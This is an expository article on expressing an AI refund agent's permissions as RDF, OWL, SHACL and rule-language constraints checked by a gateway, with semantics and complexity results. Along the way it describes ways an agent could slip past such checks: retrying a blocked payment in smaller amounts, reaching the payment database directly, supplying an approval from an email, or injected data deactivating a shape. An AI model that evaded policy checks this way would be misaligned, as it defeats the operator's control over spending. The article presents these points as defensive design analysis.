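# Can Ontology Constraints Express What an AI Agent Is Allowed to Do?

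## Ontologies, constraints and the check on an agent's action

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary. It consists of classes (customer, order, manager), properties (placed by, reports to), and axioms that relate them, e.g. that every manager is an employee. Organizations use ontologies to give data from many sources one agreed meaning. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, maintains the best-known languages for writing ontologies and for checking data against stated conditions.

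An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as paying a refund or sending an email, and other software carries them out. A company can limit those actions by instructing the model, but the model may misread the instruction. The company could instead use an ontology language to state the policy as axioms, constraints or rules, and have ordinary software test each action before it happens. A refund policy depends on who is a manager and what counts as a delivered order, and ontologies are designed to define such terms. However, W3C designed its languages to describe and check data, not to determine which actions are permitted.

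### A refund agent with eight rules

The example throughout is an invented one. An online shop has an agent that pays refunds. Employees in customer service pass requests to it; the agent reads the correspondence, works out the order and the amount, and calls the shop's payment software. The employee who passes on the request is the requester. Eight rules bind the agent:

- R1: Refund only delivered orders.
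- R2: Above 200 euros, a manager must approve the refund.
- R3: The approver must be the requester's own line manager.
- R4: The amount may not exceed the approver's limit.
- R5: Each order gets one refund at most.
- R6: Refunds may come to at most 1,000 euros a day in total.
- R7: Notify the customer within 24 hours.
- R8: Pay no refund to a customer flagged for fraud, unless the legal department releases it.

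A new employee could learn these rules in a minute or two, but they differ a good deal in what a checker has to look at. R1 requires one fact about one order. For R3, the checker has to follow two paths through the records, from the request to its approver and from the requester to a line manager, and confirm that they end at the same person. R4 compares a number in the request with a number in someone's staff record. R5 and R6 depend on what the agent did earlier, R7 depends on something that has not yet happened when the money leaves, and R8 contains an exception.

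### The same four statements in RDF, OWL, SHACL and rules

Suppose that Ana, in customer service, passes on a request for 350 euros, and that the request names Ben as approver. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is W3C's data model for statements of this kind. Each statement is a triple, with a subject, a property and an object:

| Subject | Property | Object |
|---|---|---|
| request17 | type | RefundRequest |
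| request17 | amount | 350 |
| request17 | requestedBy | ana |
| request17 | approvedBy | ben |

A set of triples is called an RDF graph because one can draw it as points joined by labelled arrows. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats a property as a relation between two things, so RDF can express relations among three or more things only indirectly. A refund involves an employee, an amount, an approver and an order, so the request gets its own name, request17, and a separate triple links it to each of them. A graph is also a static snapshot, so adding a triple produces a different graph. W3C does not fix what most names refer to, so nothing in RDF connects the name "ben" with a particular person on the payroll.

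OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds inference. It is based on description logics, a family of logics for classes and properties. Suppose the shop's ontology contains the axiom that whoever approves a refund request is a manager. From this axiom and the fourth triple, a reasoner (a program that derives consequences) derives a fifth triple, which says that Ben is a manager. The graph entails this triple, meaning that the triple holds in every possible state of the world in which the graph is true. If the ontology also contains the axiom that no trainee is a manager, and the data list Ben as a trainee, then no possible state of the world satisfies all of these statements, and the graph is inconsistent. Without such a contradiction, the axiom about approvers only leads the reasoner to infer that Ben is a manager, and never to treat his approval as a violation.

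SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, can check data against the same sentence. A shape is a named set of conditions, usually with a target that specifies which nodes must meet them. Here the target is the class RefundRequest, and the condition is that every value of approvedBy is a manager. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) defines validation as a process that takes a data graph and a graph of shapes and produces a report of whether the data conform, with an entry for each violation. The four triples do not conform. None of them makes Ben a manager, so request17 fails, even though the OWL reasoner derived from the same data that he is one. The 2026 text is a working draft; W3C's formally recommended version dates from 2017.

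*A Review of SHACL* (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021) gives a more everyday example. A shape requires every employee to have an office number, and the data contain none for an employee called Anne. The graph fails validation even though Anne may well have an office. A client without an office number causes no violation, because the shape targets only employees.

These results depend on two different assumptions about missing facts. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that nobody has stated is unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it counts as false. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2026), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, regard this as the one fundamental difference between OWL and SHACL, which otherwise share many features. OWL is used to infer facts from incomplete data, whereas SHACL treats the data as complete. The difference matters for a policy wherever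 a rule depends on whether a record is missing, as R8 does with the fraud flag.

The two languages can work together, which is often desirable for a policy on agents. Oudshoorn and colleagues use a toy database in which John has a pet, Ace, and Linda has a pet bird, Blu. A constraint says that a pet owner must have a pet. John passes on the data alone, but Linda passes only if the validator also uses the axiom that pet birds are pets. W3C makes such inference optional for SHACL processors, but a processor must signal a failure if the shapes call for a kind of inference it does not support. The exception is subclass relations, which every processor follows. If the records list Ben as a team lead, and another triple makes team leads a subclass of managers, request17 passes. By default, though, the processor looks for that triple in the data graph, and many organizations keep such triples with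 the ontology instead.

Rule languages are the remaining ingredient. A rule is an if-then statement that derives new triples from old ones. In the notation of W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026), a working draft from February, one could write:

`RULE { ?r :needs :Approval } WHERE { ?r :amount ?a FILTER ( ?a > 200 ) }`

The question marks introduce variables. The rule adds a triple to anything with an amount above 200, marking it as needing approval, so request17 gets that triple. An engine applies the rules repeatedly until no new triples appear, so a rule can use triples added by another rule or by itself. By November the same editors had turned the draft into W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), named after SPARQL, the query language for RDF. In their running example, a database has a known security flaw. A rule passes the exposure along a chain of any length, first to the application server that queries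 the database and then to the frontend that calls the server.

The November draft also has negation as failure, a test that succeeds when the engine finds no match for a pattern. With it, the shop could block every request that needs approval and has no approvedBy triple. The test is safe only after all the rules that might produce a match have finished, so the engine sorts the rules into layers and completes each layer before starting the next. OWL is monotonic, meaning that adding statements never withdraws a conclusion, but rules that use negation as failure lose this property. If Ben's approval is added to the data and the rules are run afresh, the request is no longer blocked. This is arguably the right behavior for permissions, since an approval should change whether a request is allowed.

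### From tool call to decision

An agent acts through tool calls, structured messages that each name a tool and supply its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard that connects language models with outside software, adds to each call the protocol version and the calling program's identity and capabilities. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request is now independent and may reach any copy of the server. In Ana's case, the message might contain the tool name "process_refund", an order number and the amount 350, but it would not contain the order's delivery status, the name of Ana's line manager, Ben's limit or the day's total so far. The tool's input schema, which describes the arguments it accepts, can ensure that the amount is a number, but whether that amount is allowed depends on facts outside the message.

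When the agent proposes a call, software between the agent and the tool, often a gateway, intercepts the message before the call runs and describes it as a graph. The tool name becomes the type RefundRequest, the arguments become triples for the amount and the order, and the login data identify the requester. The gateway then fetches what the policy needs from other systems, such as the delivery record, the staff directory and the list of earlier refunds. A checker compares the combined graph with the policy. Depending on the policy language, the result is a validation report, a contradiction or a derived triple that permits or blocks the request. The gateway then passes the call to the payment software or refuses it.

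Security engineers settled on this division of labour well before language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), a system grants or denies a request according to attributes of the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. The guide separates a policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or stops it, from a policy decision point, which computes the answer, and a policy information point, which supplies the attributes. It allows requests from software as well as people, on the basis that software always operates on behalf of a person or organization. This is why requestedBy points to Ana in the refund example. If it pointed to the agent, there would be no line manager for R3 to check.

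AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a check of this design, and the worked example in its *Policy Overview* is also a refund. A user named "refund-agent" calls a refund tool for order 12345 with an amount of 450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a login token, the action from the tool's name and the amount from the arguments. It checks these against a policy that permits this user to make refunds below 500 dollars, and allows the call. The policy is written in Cedar, AWS's own language for access rules, and uses no ontology. The engine allows a call if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. It therefore refuses any call that no policy permits, a principle known as default deny, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

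SHACL does the opposite and treats data as conforming unless something violates a shape. If the gateway leaves out the first of the four triples, the one that makes request17 a RefundRequest, the shape has no target, so nothing is tested and the data conform. A gateway built on SHACL therefore needs a separate default-deny rule, such as refusing any call that the right shape has not tested. It also has to refuse calls when the SHACL processor fails, because a gateway that checks only for violations would let them through. A processor may run out of memory or give up on shapes that refer back to themselves, and W3C leaves each implementation to signal such failures in its own way.

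An agent will often try again after a refusal. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol leaves the choice of tool to the model, and it classes breaches of business logic as errors that the calling program should return to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry. This is sensible when a date is in the wrong format, but it can undermine a spending rule. If R2 blocks a payment of 350 euros, the agent may well try 200 and then 150, neither of which needs a manager's approval. Only R5 can prevent this, and only if the checker's graph includes the first payment. As a separate safeguard, the page recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

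The location of the check matters as much as its content. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* stresses that evaluation takes place outside the agent's code, so enforcement does not depend on how a developer built the agent, and manipulating the agent is less likely to bypass the policy. This is an advantage over instructions in a prompt, but it applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. An agent that also has a password to the payment database can access it directly, without any policy check. AWS's engine also has a mode that only logs its decisions, which is useful for trials but gives no protection.

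### Stating the rule, deciding it, and having the facts

The reliability of such a check depends on three separate things, and getting one right is little indication that the others are right. NIST says that what an attribute-based policy can do is limited by the language it is written in and the richness of the available attributes. The third limit is computing time.

A language may be unable to state a rule at all. AWS says its service does not yet support comparisons of dates and times, so it cannot express the 24 hours in R7. Sometimes the language can state the rule, but the obvious wording fails. The November draft of W3C's rule language can add up amounts, as R6 requires, but it produces a total only when there is something to add. In the draft's example, a component with no known vulnerabilities receives no count, not even zero. Suppose the shop permits a refund if today's total plus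 the new amount stays within 1,000 euros. On the day's first request there is no total, so the condition has no match and the agent cannot refund anyone until the rule's author adds a default.

A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly after finitely many steps, but those steps may still take far too long for a customer waiting on the telephone. Logicians therefore also measure how the computation required grows with the input. Data complexity measures this growth when the policy stays fixed and only the data grows, while combined complexity lets both grow. The shop's eight rules will change perhaps twice a year and its orders pile up daily, so data complexity is the better guide to running time, and combined complexity shows the risk of long policies. The two measures can differ greatly. For SHACL together with one sizeable fragment of OWL, Oudshoorn and colleagues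 proved that validation takes polynomial time in the size of the data but, in the worst case, exponential time when the ontology and the shapes also count as input.

The difficulty also depends on the question. Validation checks a single graph, the one that describes Ana's request and the surrounding facts. Before the policy goes live, its author may also want to check satisfiability and containment. Constraints are satisfiable if at least one graph could meet them; if none could, two rules conflict. One set of constraints is contained in another if every graph that meets the first also meets the second, so a containment check can show that a revised policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Both checks are harder than validation because they cover infinitely many possible graphs. There is commercial demand for checks of this kind. AWS runs automated reasoning over new Cedar policies to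 find conditions that nothing could satisfy and policies that permit too much.

A reasoner will not find errors in the facts or the vocabulary if the wrong version is also logically valid. NIST observes that rules in ordinary language may be ambiguous and hard to put into a form that a machine can enforce, and this applies to R1 to R8. For example, an order of three parcels may or may not count as delivered when two have arrived, and the "day" in R6 could be a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. Departments may also use different words for the same role. In NIST's example, one organization has a "Job Lead" where another has a "Task Lead", and somebody must maintain the mapping between them.

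Facts can also go out of date. If Ben gave up his team on Friday but the staff directory isn't updated until Monday, then over the weekend the checker will confirm, by valid reasoning, that Ana's line manager has approved. A fact from the wrong source is worse. Everything in R2, R3 and R4 depends on the fourth triple, which records Ben's approval. If an approval system writes that triple after Ben has pressed a button, the rules test Ben's decision. If the agent supplies it after finding Ben's name in an email from the customer, the check can pass even though Ben never approved anything.

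## What logic shows about missing facts

In the last example, the data contained an approval, but it was unclear who had supplied it. Often the record is missing, because the courier doesn't upload its deliveries until the evening or nobody has pressed the approval button. An OWL reasoner and a SHACL validator treat missing records in opposite ways, and R1, R2 and R5 show three forms of this difference.

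### Three rules in two languages

Description logic has a compact notation for OWL axioms. In that notation the three rules look like this:

| Rule | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | RefundRequest ⊑ ∀forOrder.DeliveredOrder | Any order that a refund request is for is a delivered order |
| R2 | LargeRefund ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Manager | Every large refund has at least one approver who is a manager |
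| R5 | Order ⊑ ≤1 hasRefund | Every order has at most one refund |

The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left fits the description on the right. To keep numbers out of the logic, suppose the gateway itself compares 350 with 200 and puts request17 in the class LargeRefund.

For R1, suppose the data records that request17 is a refund request for order52 but includes nothing about a delivery. The reasoner derives from the axiom that order52 is a delivered order, although it may not have been delivered yet. A SHACL shape with the same content requires every value of forOrder to be a DeliveredOrder. The validator finds no triple that makes order52 a DeliveredOrder, so it reports a violation. W3C's 2017 SHACL recommendation has a similar example, in which a man called Calvin fails validation because no triple describes his employer as a company.

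For R2, if the triple that names Ben is deleted, the reasoner infers that some manager approved request17 but can't identify which one. The approver is Ben in some states of the world that fit the data and somebody else in others, but every such state has an approver. If a gateway queried whether a manager had approved the request, the answer would be yes, but a query for which manager would return no results. The SHACL validator reports a violation if the shape requires at least one approver. The earlier condition, that every value of approvedBy is a manager, isn't enough here because a request with no approver satisfies it.

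For R5, let order52 have two refunds, refund1 and refund2. OWL doesn't assume that different names refer to different things, so the reasoner satisfies the axiom by concluding that these are two names for a single refund. If someone declares refund1 and refund2 to be different, the graph becomes inconsistent. The gateway must treat that as a refusal and stop querying the graph, since every triple follows from an inconsistent graph, including one that permits the refund. Declaring a thousand refunds different pair by pair would take 499,500 declarations. OWL has a shorthand that declares a whole list different at once, but somebody still has to add each new refund to the list. A SHACL validator needs no such declarations. It counts two names where the shape permits one value and reports a violation, as in W3C's example of a man with two social security numbers.

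OWL's answers are right for the job it was designed for. A patient has a blood group even if a hospital database doesn't list it, and a program that combines several such databases should be able to rely on that. The conclusion about R5 may even be true. If the payment provider exports a refund as refund1 and the accounting system exports the same refund as refund2, there was only one refund, and the SHACL violation is a false alarm. An OWL axiom states a fact, and the reasoner infers what else must be true. R1, R2 and R5 are requirements that an agent may fail to meet, and an axiom cannot express the difference between a requirement and a fact.

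SHACL does a narrower check, testing whether this particular graph contains what the shapes require. That is closer to what the shop needs, because it wants evidence of an approval before it pays, and the existence of an approver somewhere doesn't provide that evidence.

### Where the closed-world answer is wrong

A validator that counts unrecorded facts as false will make mistakes, and the rule determines whether it wrongly refuses a refund or wrongly allows one. R1 and R2 require a record to be present, so if the courier is late with its upload, the gateway refuses a refund that the customer deserves. This is annoying but loses the shop no money. R5 and R8 require a record to be absent, so if an earlier refund or a fraud flag is missing from the graph, the request conforms and the agent pays. The shop can make these rules safer by rewriting them to require a positive record, such as a statement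 from the payment system that order52 has had no refund so far, so that missing data blocks the payment.

Counting names can also miss a second refund. Suppose the payment software reuses the name refund1 when the agent repeats a call. Both payments produce the same triple, and the graph contains that triple only once because a graph is a set.

Ahmetaj, Merkl and Pichler (2024) point out in *Consistent Query Answering over SHACL Constraints* that such gaps and errors are normal in large graphs that change often. In their example, every student must have exactly one ID and at least one enrolment. One student, John, fails because his enrolment is missing from the data, and another, Ben, fails because the data give him two IDs. The paper studies repairs, which are sets of additions and deletions that make the graph valid. Deleting either of Ben's IDs would satisfy the constraint, but the logic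 can't determine which one is wrong. This method is a poor fit for permissions. Request17 violates R1 because the triple recording order52 as delivered is missing, so the smallest repair is to add that triple, but whether order52 was delivered is the fact in dispute. A more cautious approach accepts only answers that hold in every repair, but Ahmetaj and colleagues found that every variant they considered is computationally intractable.

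Old facts cause the opposite error, as the outdated staff directory did with Ben. A validator treats every triple in the graph as true, whatever its age, so the gateway has to record when it fetched each fact and reject facts older than a set limit.

The third error concerns actions that nobody thought of. Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool that issues vouchers. The gateway turns each call into a VoucherRequest, but no shape targets that class, so the agent can hand out 350 euros in vouchers without approval. A gap in the class hierarchy has the same effect. In W3C's example, a shape targets persons, and a node called House has the class Nephrologist. No triple links Nephrologist to Person as a subclass, so the validator never checks House against the shape.

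### Building default deny in SHACL

SHACL can itself express most of the default-deny rule that such a gateway needs. While the gateway checks a proposed call, it can give the call a fixed name, say currentCall, and the policy can contain one shape for that name:

```
:EveryCallShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode :currentCall ;
    sh:or ( :RefundShape :OrderLookupShape ) .
```

The shape requires currentCall to conform to at least one of the two shapes in the list. A voucher call conforms to neither, so the validator reports a violation. Because the shape targets currentCall by name instead of by class, the validator tests it even if its type triple is missing. W3C does not require a target node to occur in the data, so the validator still tests currentCall if the translation from message to graph fails and the data graph is empty. The call then fails as long as both listed shapes require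 something to be present. A shape with only conditions on "every value" would let an empty call through, so each shape should at least require a specific tool name, and RefundShape should also require an amount, an order and a requester.

Arguments need the same care as tools. The payment software might later accept an optional argument for the account that receives the money, and a policy written earlier would have no rule about it. SHACL lets an author close a shape, which makes any property outside a stated list a violation. In W3C's example, Calvin also fails because he has a birth date, which the closed shape for persons does not list. A closed RefundShape would block calls with the new argument until somebody decided how to handle it.

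Deactivating a SHACL shape is dangerous in this design because, under the 2017 recommendation, every node conforms to a deactivated shape. A developer who deactivates RefundShape to stop refunds would instead make the first entry in the list true for every call, including vouchers. A data graph can also contain a triple that suggests a further shapes graph, and W3C says a processor should add that graph to the shapes it uses. An outsider who can get such a triple into the data could use the suggested graph to deactivate RefundShape. The gateway should use its own fixed shapes graph and ignore any suggested in the data.

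W3C's 2026 draft adds a target that selects nodes by a condition, such as having a tool name. This would suit a check on a whole log of past calls, where targeting nodes by fixed names is impractical. W3C warns that some engines may have to check every node to find the targets.

### Closing part of an ontology

Logicians have also made OWL treat some of the data as complete. One approach separates ordinary axioms, which add facts, from integrity constraints, which only test them. Motik, Horrocks and Sattler worked on this in *Bridging the gap between OWL and relational databases* (2007). Oudshoorn and colleagues describe the method as a test in minimal models. A model is a possible state of the world in which the data and the axioms are true, and a minimal model contains only the facts that the data and the ordinary axioms require. If R1 is an integrity constraint and no ordinary axiom concerns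 the delivery of order52, the minimal model contains no delivery and the constraint fails, as in SHACL. If the ontology's author instead treats R1 as an ordinary axiom, R1 supplies the missing delivery itself.

Another approach is to declare individual classes or properties closed. A closed class has exactly the members listed in the data, and a closed property holds only between the pairs listed there. If approvedBy is closed and the data list no approver for request17, an unlisted approver can no longer satisfy the axiom for R2, so the graph is inconsistent and the gateway can refuse. Ahmetaj and colleagues note that SHACL is closely related to a description logic in which all properties and some classes are closed.

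Choosing what to close is difficult. Suppose approvedBy is closed, the class Manager is open, and the only approver on record is a trainee. The axiom for R2 requires an approver who is a manager, so the reasoner infers that the trainee is a manager. Closing Manager as well prevents this, but it also blocks legitimate inferences. If the data list Ben only as a team lead and the ontology classifies team leads as managers, then Ben must be a manager, but the closed list of managers omits him. Because of this contradiction, the gateway refuses a request that Ben properly approved. The shop would want to infer that Ben is a manager before treating the list of managers as complete.

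### Validating what the ontology implies

Oudshoorn and colleagues base their 2026 account on this order, with inference first and closure second. Linda's pet bird was the simplest case, but the idea becomes difficult when constraints contain negation or when axioms assert that something unnamed exists.

Oudshoorn and colleagues reject defining conformance by certain-answer semantics, the usual approach in description logic, under which a graph conforms only if the constraint holds in every model of the data and the ontology. Suppose Linda has a pet, Blu, who is a bird, the ontology is empty, and the constraint says that Linda must have a pet that is not a dog. An ordinary SHACL validator accepts this graph. Under certain-answer semantics Linda fails, because nothing rules out that Blu is both a bird and a dog. Adding an axiom does not always help. Suppose John has a hamster, and the constraint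 requires him to have a pet and all his pets to be harmless. Even with an axiom that hamsters are harmless, John fails, because he could have a second, dangerous pet that nobody recorded.

Certain-answer semantics is called too weak because it validates too little. Under it, the gateway would refuse almost everything. No order would ever pass R5, because for any order there is a possible world with another, unrecorded refund. No customer would pass R8 unless the ontology could prove that the customer had no fraud flag.

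The alternative is to check the constraint in one well-chosen model. A standard procedure called the chase builds such a model by repeatedly applying the axioms to the data, adding an unnamed individual wherever an axiom says that something exists. The result is universal, meaning that one can map it into every other model without losing a fact. All variants of the chase give the same validation results for constraints without negation, but their results can differ for constraints with negation.

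Oudshoorn and colleagues show this with an ontology in which every pet owner has a pet, every pet owner has a winged pet, and winged pets are pets. In the data, Linda is a pet owner and has a winged pet, the bird Blu. Blu already satisfies all three axioms, but one common variant, the Skolem chase, still adds two unnamed pets, one for each of the first two axioms. Neither is known to be a bird. If the constraint requires Linda to have a pet that is not a bird, she passes only because of a pet that the procedure added.

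In the refund example, this would be a security hole. Suppose Ana approves her own request, the ontology says that every large refund has an approver, and a shape requires an approver other than Ana. The Skolem chase adds an unnamed second approver, who is not Ana, so the request passes. The chase can also block good requests. If Ben has approved and the shape requires every approver to work in customer service, the request fails because the unnamed approver has no department.

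The proposed solution is the austere canonical model, which adds as little as possible. Its construction first adds every fact that the axioms imply about named individuals. Then, for each individual, it adds unnamed neighbours only to satisfy "has at least one" axioms that the existing neighbours do not. If one new neighbour can satisfy two axioms, the construction does not add a second. It then repeats this for the new individuals. In the example above it adds no pets, and in the refund example it adds no second approver, so Ana's self-approval fails. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that the result is a core, a structure without redundant parts, and that it is the only universal model with this property, apart from the labels of the unnamed individuals.

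The austere model still adds an individual when an axiom requires one and the data contain no candidate. Suppose the shop puts the axiom for R2 in its ontology and also writes a shape that requires a manager's approval. If nobody has approved request17, the model adds an unnamed manager as the approver, so the axiom meant to enforce the rule lets the request pass the shape. An axiom from another department can cause the same problem. If the personnel ontology includes an axiom that every employee has a line manager, a new colleague with no manager on record passes a shape that requires one. The shop should therefore state its rules only as shapes and use the ontology only for definitions. A shape can also require the approver to be one of several managers listed by name, which an unnamed individual can never satisfy.

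### Rewriting the shapes, and what it costs

The austere model can be infinite. If every employee has a line manager who is also an employee, the construction adds a manager for Ben, a manager for that manager, and so on. No program can build the whole model, but there are only finitely many ways to describe an individual and its immediate surroundings. Oudshoorn and colleagues use these descriptions to compute a new set of shapes that already includes the ontology's consequences. Once the implied facts about named individuals are added to the data, the data satisfies the new shapes exactly when the austere model satisfies the original ones. The new shapes do not depend on the data, so the shop would compute them once for each version of its policy.

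Avoiding the completion step too requires shapes that account for the implied facts about named individuals. Oudshoorn and colleagues show that plain SHACL is enough for this if the ontology has no "at most one" axioms. The shapes may refer back to themselves, however, which W3C's standard leaves undefined. "At most one" axioms are a problem because they can imply new links between known individuals. Suppose every employee has a budget holder, every budget holder is the employee's line manager, and nobody has more than one line manager. If Ben is Ana's line manager, he must also be her budget holder. SHACL shapes can label nodes but not the links between them, so Oudshoorn and colleagues define an extension, SHACL^b, that can label both.

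Rewriting does not change the complexity of validation. In data complexity, where the ontology and the shapes are fixed, validation is PTIME-complete, as it is for the corresponding fragment of SHACL without an ontology, so it takes time polynomial in the size of the data. In combined complexity, where the ontology and the shapes also count as input, it is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

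Validation can still take exponential time when the axioms are simpler. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove the same lower bound for an ontology that can state only that something has a neighbour, that having one kind of neighbour implies having another, and that one property is a special case of another. The shapes in this proof contain no negation. The ontology generates an infinite tree of unnamed individuals, and the shapes label each one with a step in the computation of an abstract machine, so validation amounts to running the machine. Even for a gateway with a fixed policy, the polynomial bound does not limit how much the policy contributes to the running time. The rewriting procedure in the proof of that bound considers exponentially many cases even when the input is easy.

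These results cover only part of each language. On the OWL side, they apply to a normal form of the description logic Horn-ALCHIQ. It includes the three axiom forms used for R1, R2 and R5, but it doesn't allow "or" in an axiom's conclusion, so it cannot express the rule that every approver is a manager or a lawyer. It also excludes transitive properties, such as "is senior to", because they may lead to several different core models, and it is unclear which to use. "At least two" axioms are also a problem, because if a refund needs two approvers and has them, the usual translation into the normal form produces a model with four.

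For SHACL, the rewriting and the bounds exclude counting and closed shapes, and a shape can negate only what an earlier layer has settled. They therefore don't cover R5, which has to count refunds, or the closed version of RefundShape. The formal language can't compare numbers, so the gateway has to pick out large refunds beforehand. R3 has to compare two paths to match the approver with the requester's line manager, and such a comparison must start from a node that the shape names. The fixed name currentCall meets this condition. It also meets the requirement that targets be individual nodes, although Oudshoorn and colleagues sketch a way to handle whole classes when the data graph is connected.

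### A smaller fragment that runs today

*Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) presents SHAcOWL, a tool that implements the approach. It supports a smaller ontology language, without axioms that assert the existence of something unnamed. In the paper's introductory example, every person needs a name, students are persons, and a student name is a kind of name. The tool rewrites the shape so that it also targets students and counts a student name as a name. A validator can then check the data correctly without any reasoning of its own, which is useful because many validators, including Jena and TopBraid, follow only subclass relations. In the refund example, the fact that team leads are managers would become part of the shapes, so the gateway would no longer need that triple in the data.

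On 1,500 artificial test cases, they compared the tool with the conventional method, which runs an OWL reasoner over each data graph and then validates the result.

| Method | Cases solved, depending on validator | Average time for rewriting or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SHAcOWL with Jena, TopBraid or ITB | 1,500 | 2.5 seconds |
| SHAcOWL with pySHACL | 608 | 2.5 seconds |
| Pellet reasoner | 1,267 to 1,315 | 105 seconds |
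| HermiT reasoner | 1,259 to 1,299 | 123 seconds |
| JFact reasoner | 597 or 598 | 380 seconds |

Validating the rewritten shapes took another two to three seconds on average. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because the three reasoners handle far more of OWL than these cases required. The cases were also random, and in the vast majority the data violated the shapes, whereas a gateway would presumably receive mostly acceptable requests. pySHACL did poorly because it limits how deeply shapes may refer to one another. Rewriting produces long chains of these references, and the version tested stopped with an error at depth 30.

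The tool accepts counting in shapes, so R5 is possible again, provided the ontology doesn't declare any other property to be a special case of the one being counted. If one department records refunds under hasRefund and another under hasPartialRefund, the shop cannot declare hasPartialRefund a special case of hasRefund and still count refunds under hasRefund. As in the earlier work, different names always stand for different things, so refund1 and refund2 count as two refunds without further declarations.

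The ban on axioms about unnamed individuals is arguably an advantage for a permission check. The shop can still define a manager as anyone who leads a team, and the rewritten shapes will classify Ben as one. But the shop cannot state that every large refund has an approver, so the check does not assume a missing approval exists, and request17 fails.

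## What OWL and rule languages can state

So far the gateway itself has compared 350 with 200 and put request17 in the class LargeRefund. OWL 2, the current version of OWL, can make this comparison with a definition:

`LargeRefund ≡ RefundRequest ⊓ ∃amount.decimal[> 200]`

≡ means both sides have the same members, and ⊓ means "and". A reasoner can now infer from the amount in request17 that it is a large refund.

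OWL 2 can describe an action in many other ways. A class description can use "or" and "not", count values, and mention individuals by name, so the approvers could be managers or lawyers, or exactly Ben and Carla. An axiom can declare two properties disjoint. If approvedBy and requestedBy are disjoint, nobody can approve their own request, and the graph becomes inconsistent as soon as it lists Ana under both. This works despite the open-world assumption because the two triples that clash are both in the data. OWL 2 also has property chains. The axiom

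`requestedBy ∘ hasLineManager ⊑ needsApprovalFrom`

means that whoever one reaches by going from a request to its requester, and from there to a line manager, is a person whose approval the request needs. If Ben is Ana's line manager, the reasoner derives that request17 needs approval from Ben. That looks very close to R3, which requires the approver to be the requester's own line manager. The remaining step is to check that the approver on record is the person the chain leads to, and here OWL 2 falls short.

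### Why R3 does not fit in a class description

A class description starts at one individual and moves outward along properties. A description of a properly approved refund might begin like this:

`RefundRequest ⊓ ∃approvedBy.Manager ⊓ ∃requestedBy.∃hasLineManager.Manager`

This can be drawn as a tree with the request at the root. One branch leads to an approver, and another leads to a requester and then to a line manager. *Shapes from Examples* (2026) defines such trees precisely for the small description logic EL and a matching fragment of SHACL. Class names label the points, properties label the lines, and every "has some" condition starts a new branch.

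R3 requires the two branches to end at the same person. The description above cannot express this because it has no variables, so it cannot refer back to a person already mentioned. If Carla approved the request and Ben is Ana's line manager, the request still fits the description.

A better-chosen description would not help. Take a situation in which Ben is both approver and line manager, and split him into two people with identical records, one at the end of each branch. Every description that fitted request17 before the split still fits it afterwards, as long as it names no individuals, but R3 now fails. No such description can therefore separate the requests that satisfy R3 from those that don't. (If descriptions may also follow properties backwards, one has to copy Ben's surroundings too, and the result grows into an infinite tree, but the argument is the same.)

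Logicians accept this limit because it makes automated reasoning easier. Many description logics have the tree model property, meaning that if any situation fits the axioms, a tree-shaped one does too. A reasoner can then search for a fitting situation branch by branch and stop extending a branch when it starts to repeat. According to *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation*, researchers have proposed this property to explain why description logics behave so well computationally.

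Some older systems allowed loops. *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic* covers a language that can equate two chains of attributes. If every request had a single approver and every employee a single line manager, R3 could be written as approvedBy = requestedBy ∘ hasLineManager. Trees can't represent descriptions with such equations, so the algorithm compares graphs instead. CLASSIC limits these equations to attributes, which have only one value. KL-ONE, an earlier system, did not have this restriction, and Manfred Schmidt-Schauß proved in 1989 that no procedure can always determine whether one of its classes includes another.

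Adding more of the usual operators would not be enough either. *Extensions of Simple Conceptual Graphs* (2011) cites a 1996 result that even the most expressive description logics cannot express every formula built from "and" and "there exists". The condition in R3 uses only these two operators, since it requires that there exist a requester and a manager such that three links hold.

### Getting around the limit

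Property chains offer one way to state R3 in OWL 2 as a general fact. With a raised minus sign for a property read backwards, the axiom is

`requestedBy⁻ ∘ approvedBy ⊑ hasLineManager`

It means that whoever approved an employee's request is that employee's line manager. As with R1, if Carla approves Ana's request, the reasoner infers that Carla is Ana's line manager and reports no contradiction. It would report one only if the ontology also stated that Ana has at most one line manager and that Ben and Carla are different people. OWL 2 does not permit the first of these statements, because it bans counting on any property that a chain can imply. Without this ban, reasoning would be undecidable.

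OWL 2 also excludes properties defined by chains from Self, its construct for individuals that a property links to themselves. One can therefore define a chain from a request to its requester, then to the requester's line manager, and then to a request that manager approved, but cannot use Self to check whether the chain links request17 to itself.

What does work is to name the manager:

`∃approvedBy.{ben} ⊓ ∃requestedBy.∃hasLineManager.{ben} ⊑ LineApproved`

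The braces denote the class whose only member is Ben, so both branches must now end at him. The shop needs one such axiom for each manager, which a script could generate from the staff directory. If the script misses a new manager, the gateway refuses the requests that manager approves because they lack the label LineApproved. This causes delay but no financial loss.

R4, under which the amount may not exceed the approver's limit, poses a different problem because it compares two values from the data. OWL 2 can compare a value with a constant, as in the definition of LargeRefund. Its syntax also leaves room for conditions on several values at once, but the standard defines none. A separate W3C note, *Data Range Extension: Linear Equations* (2009), adds some as an extension, but they apply only to values of a single individual, so they don't cover R4, where the amount belongs to the request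 and the limit to Ben.

If managers have only a few different limits, the shop can again write out the cases:

`∃amount.decimal[≤ 500] ⊓ ∃approvedBy.∃limit.{500} ⊑ WithinLimit`

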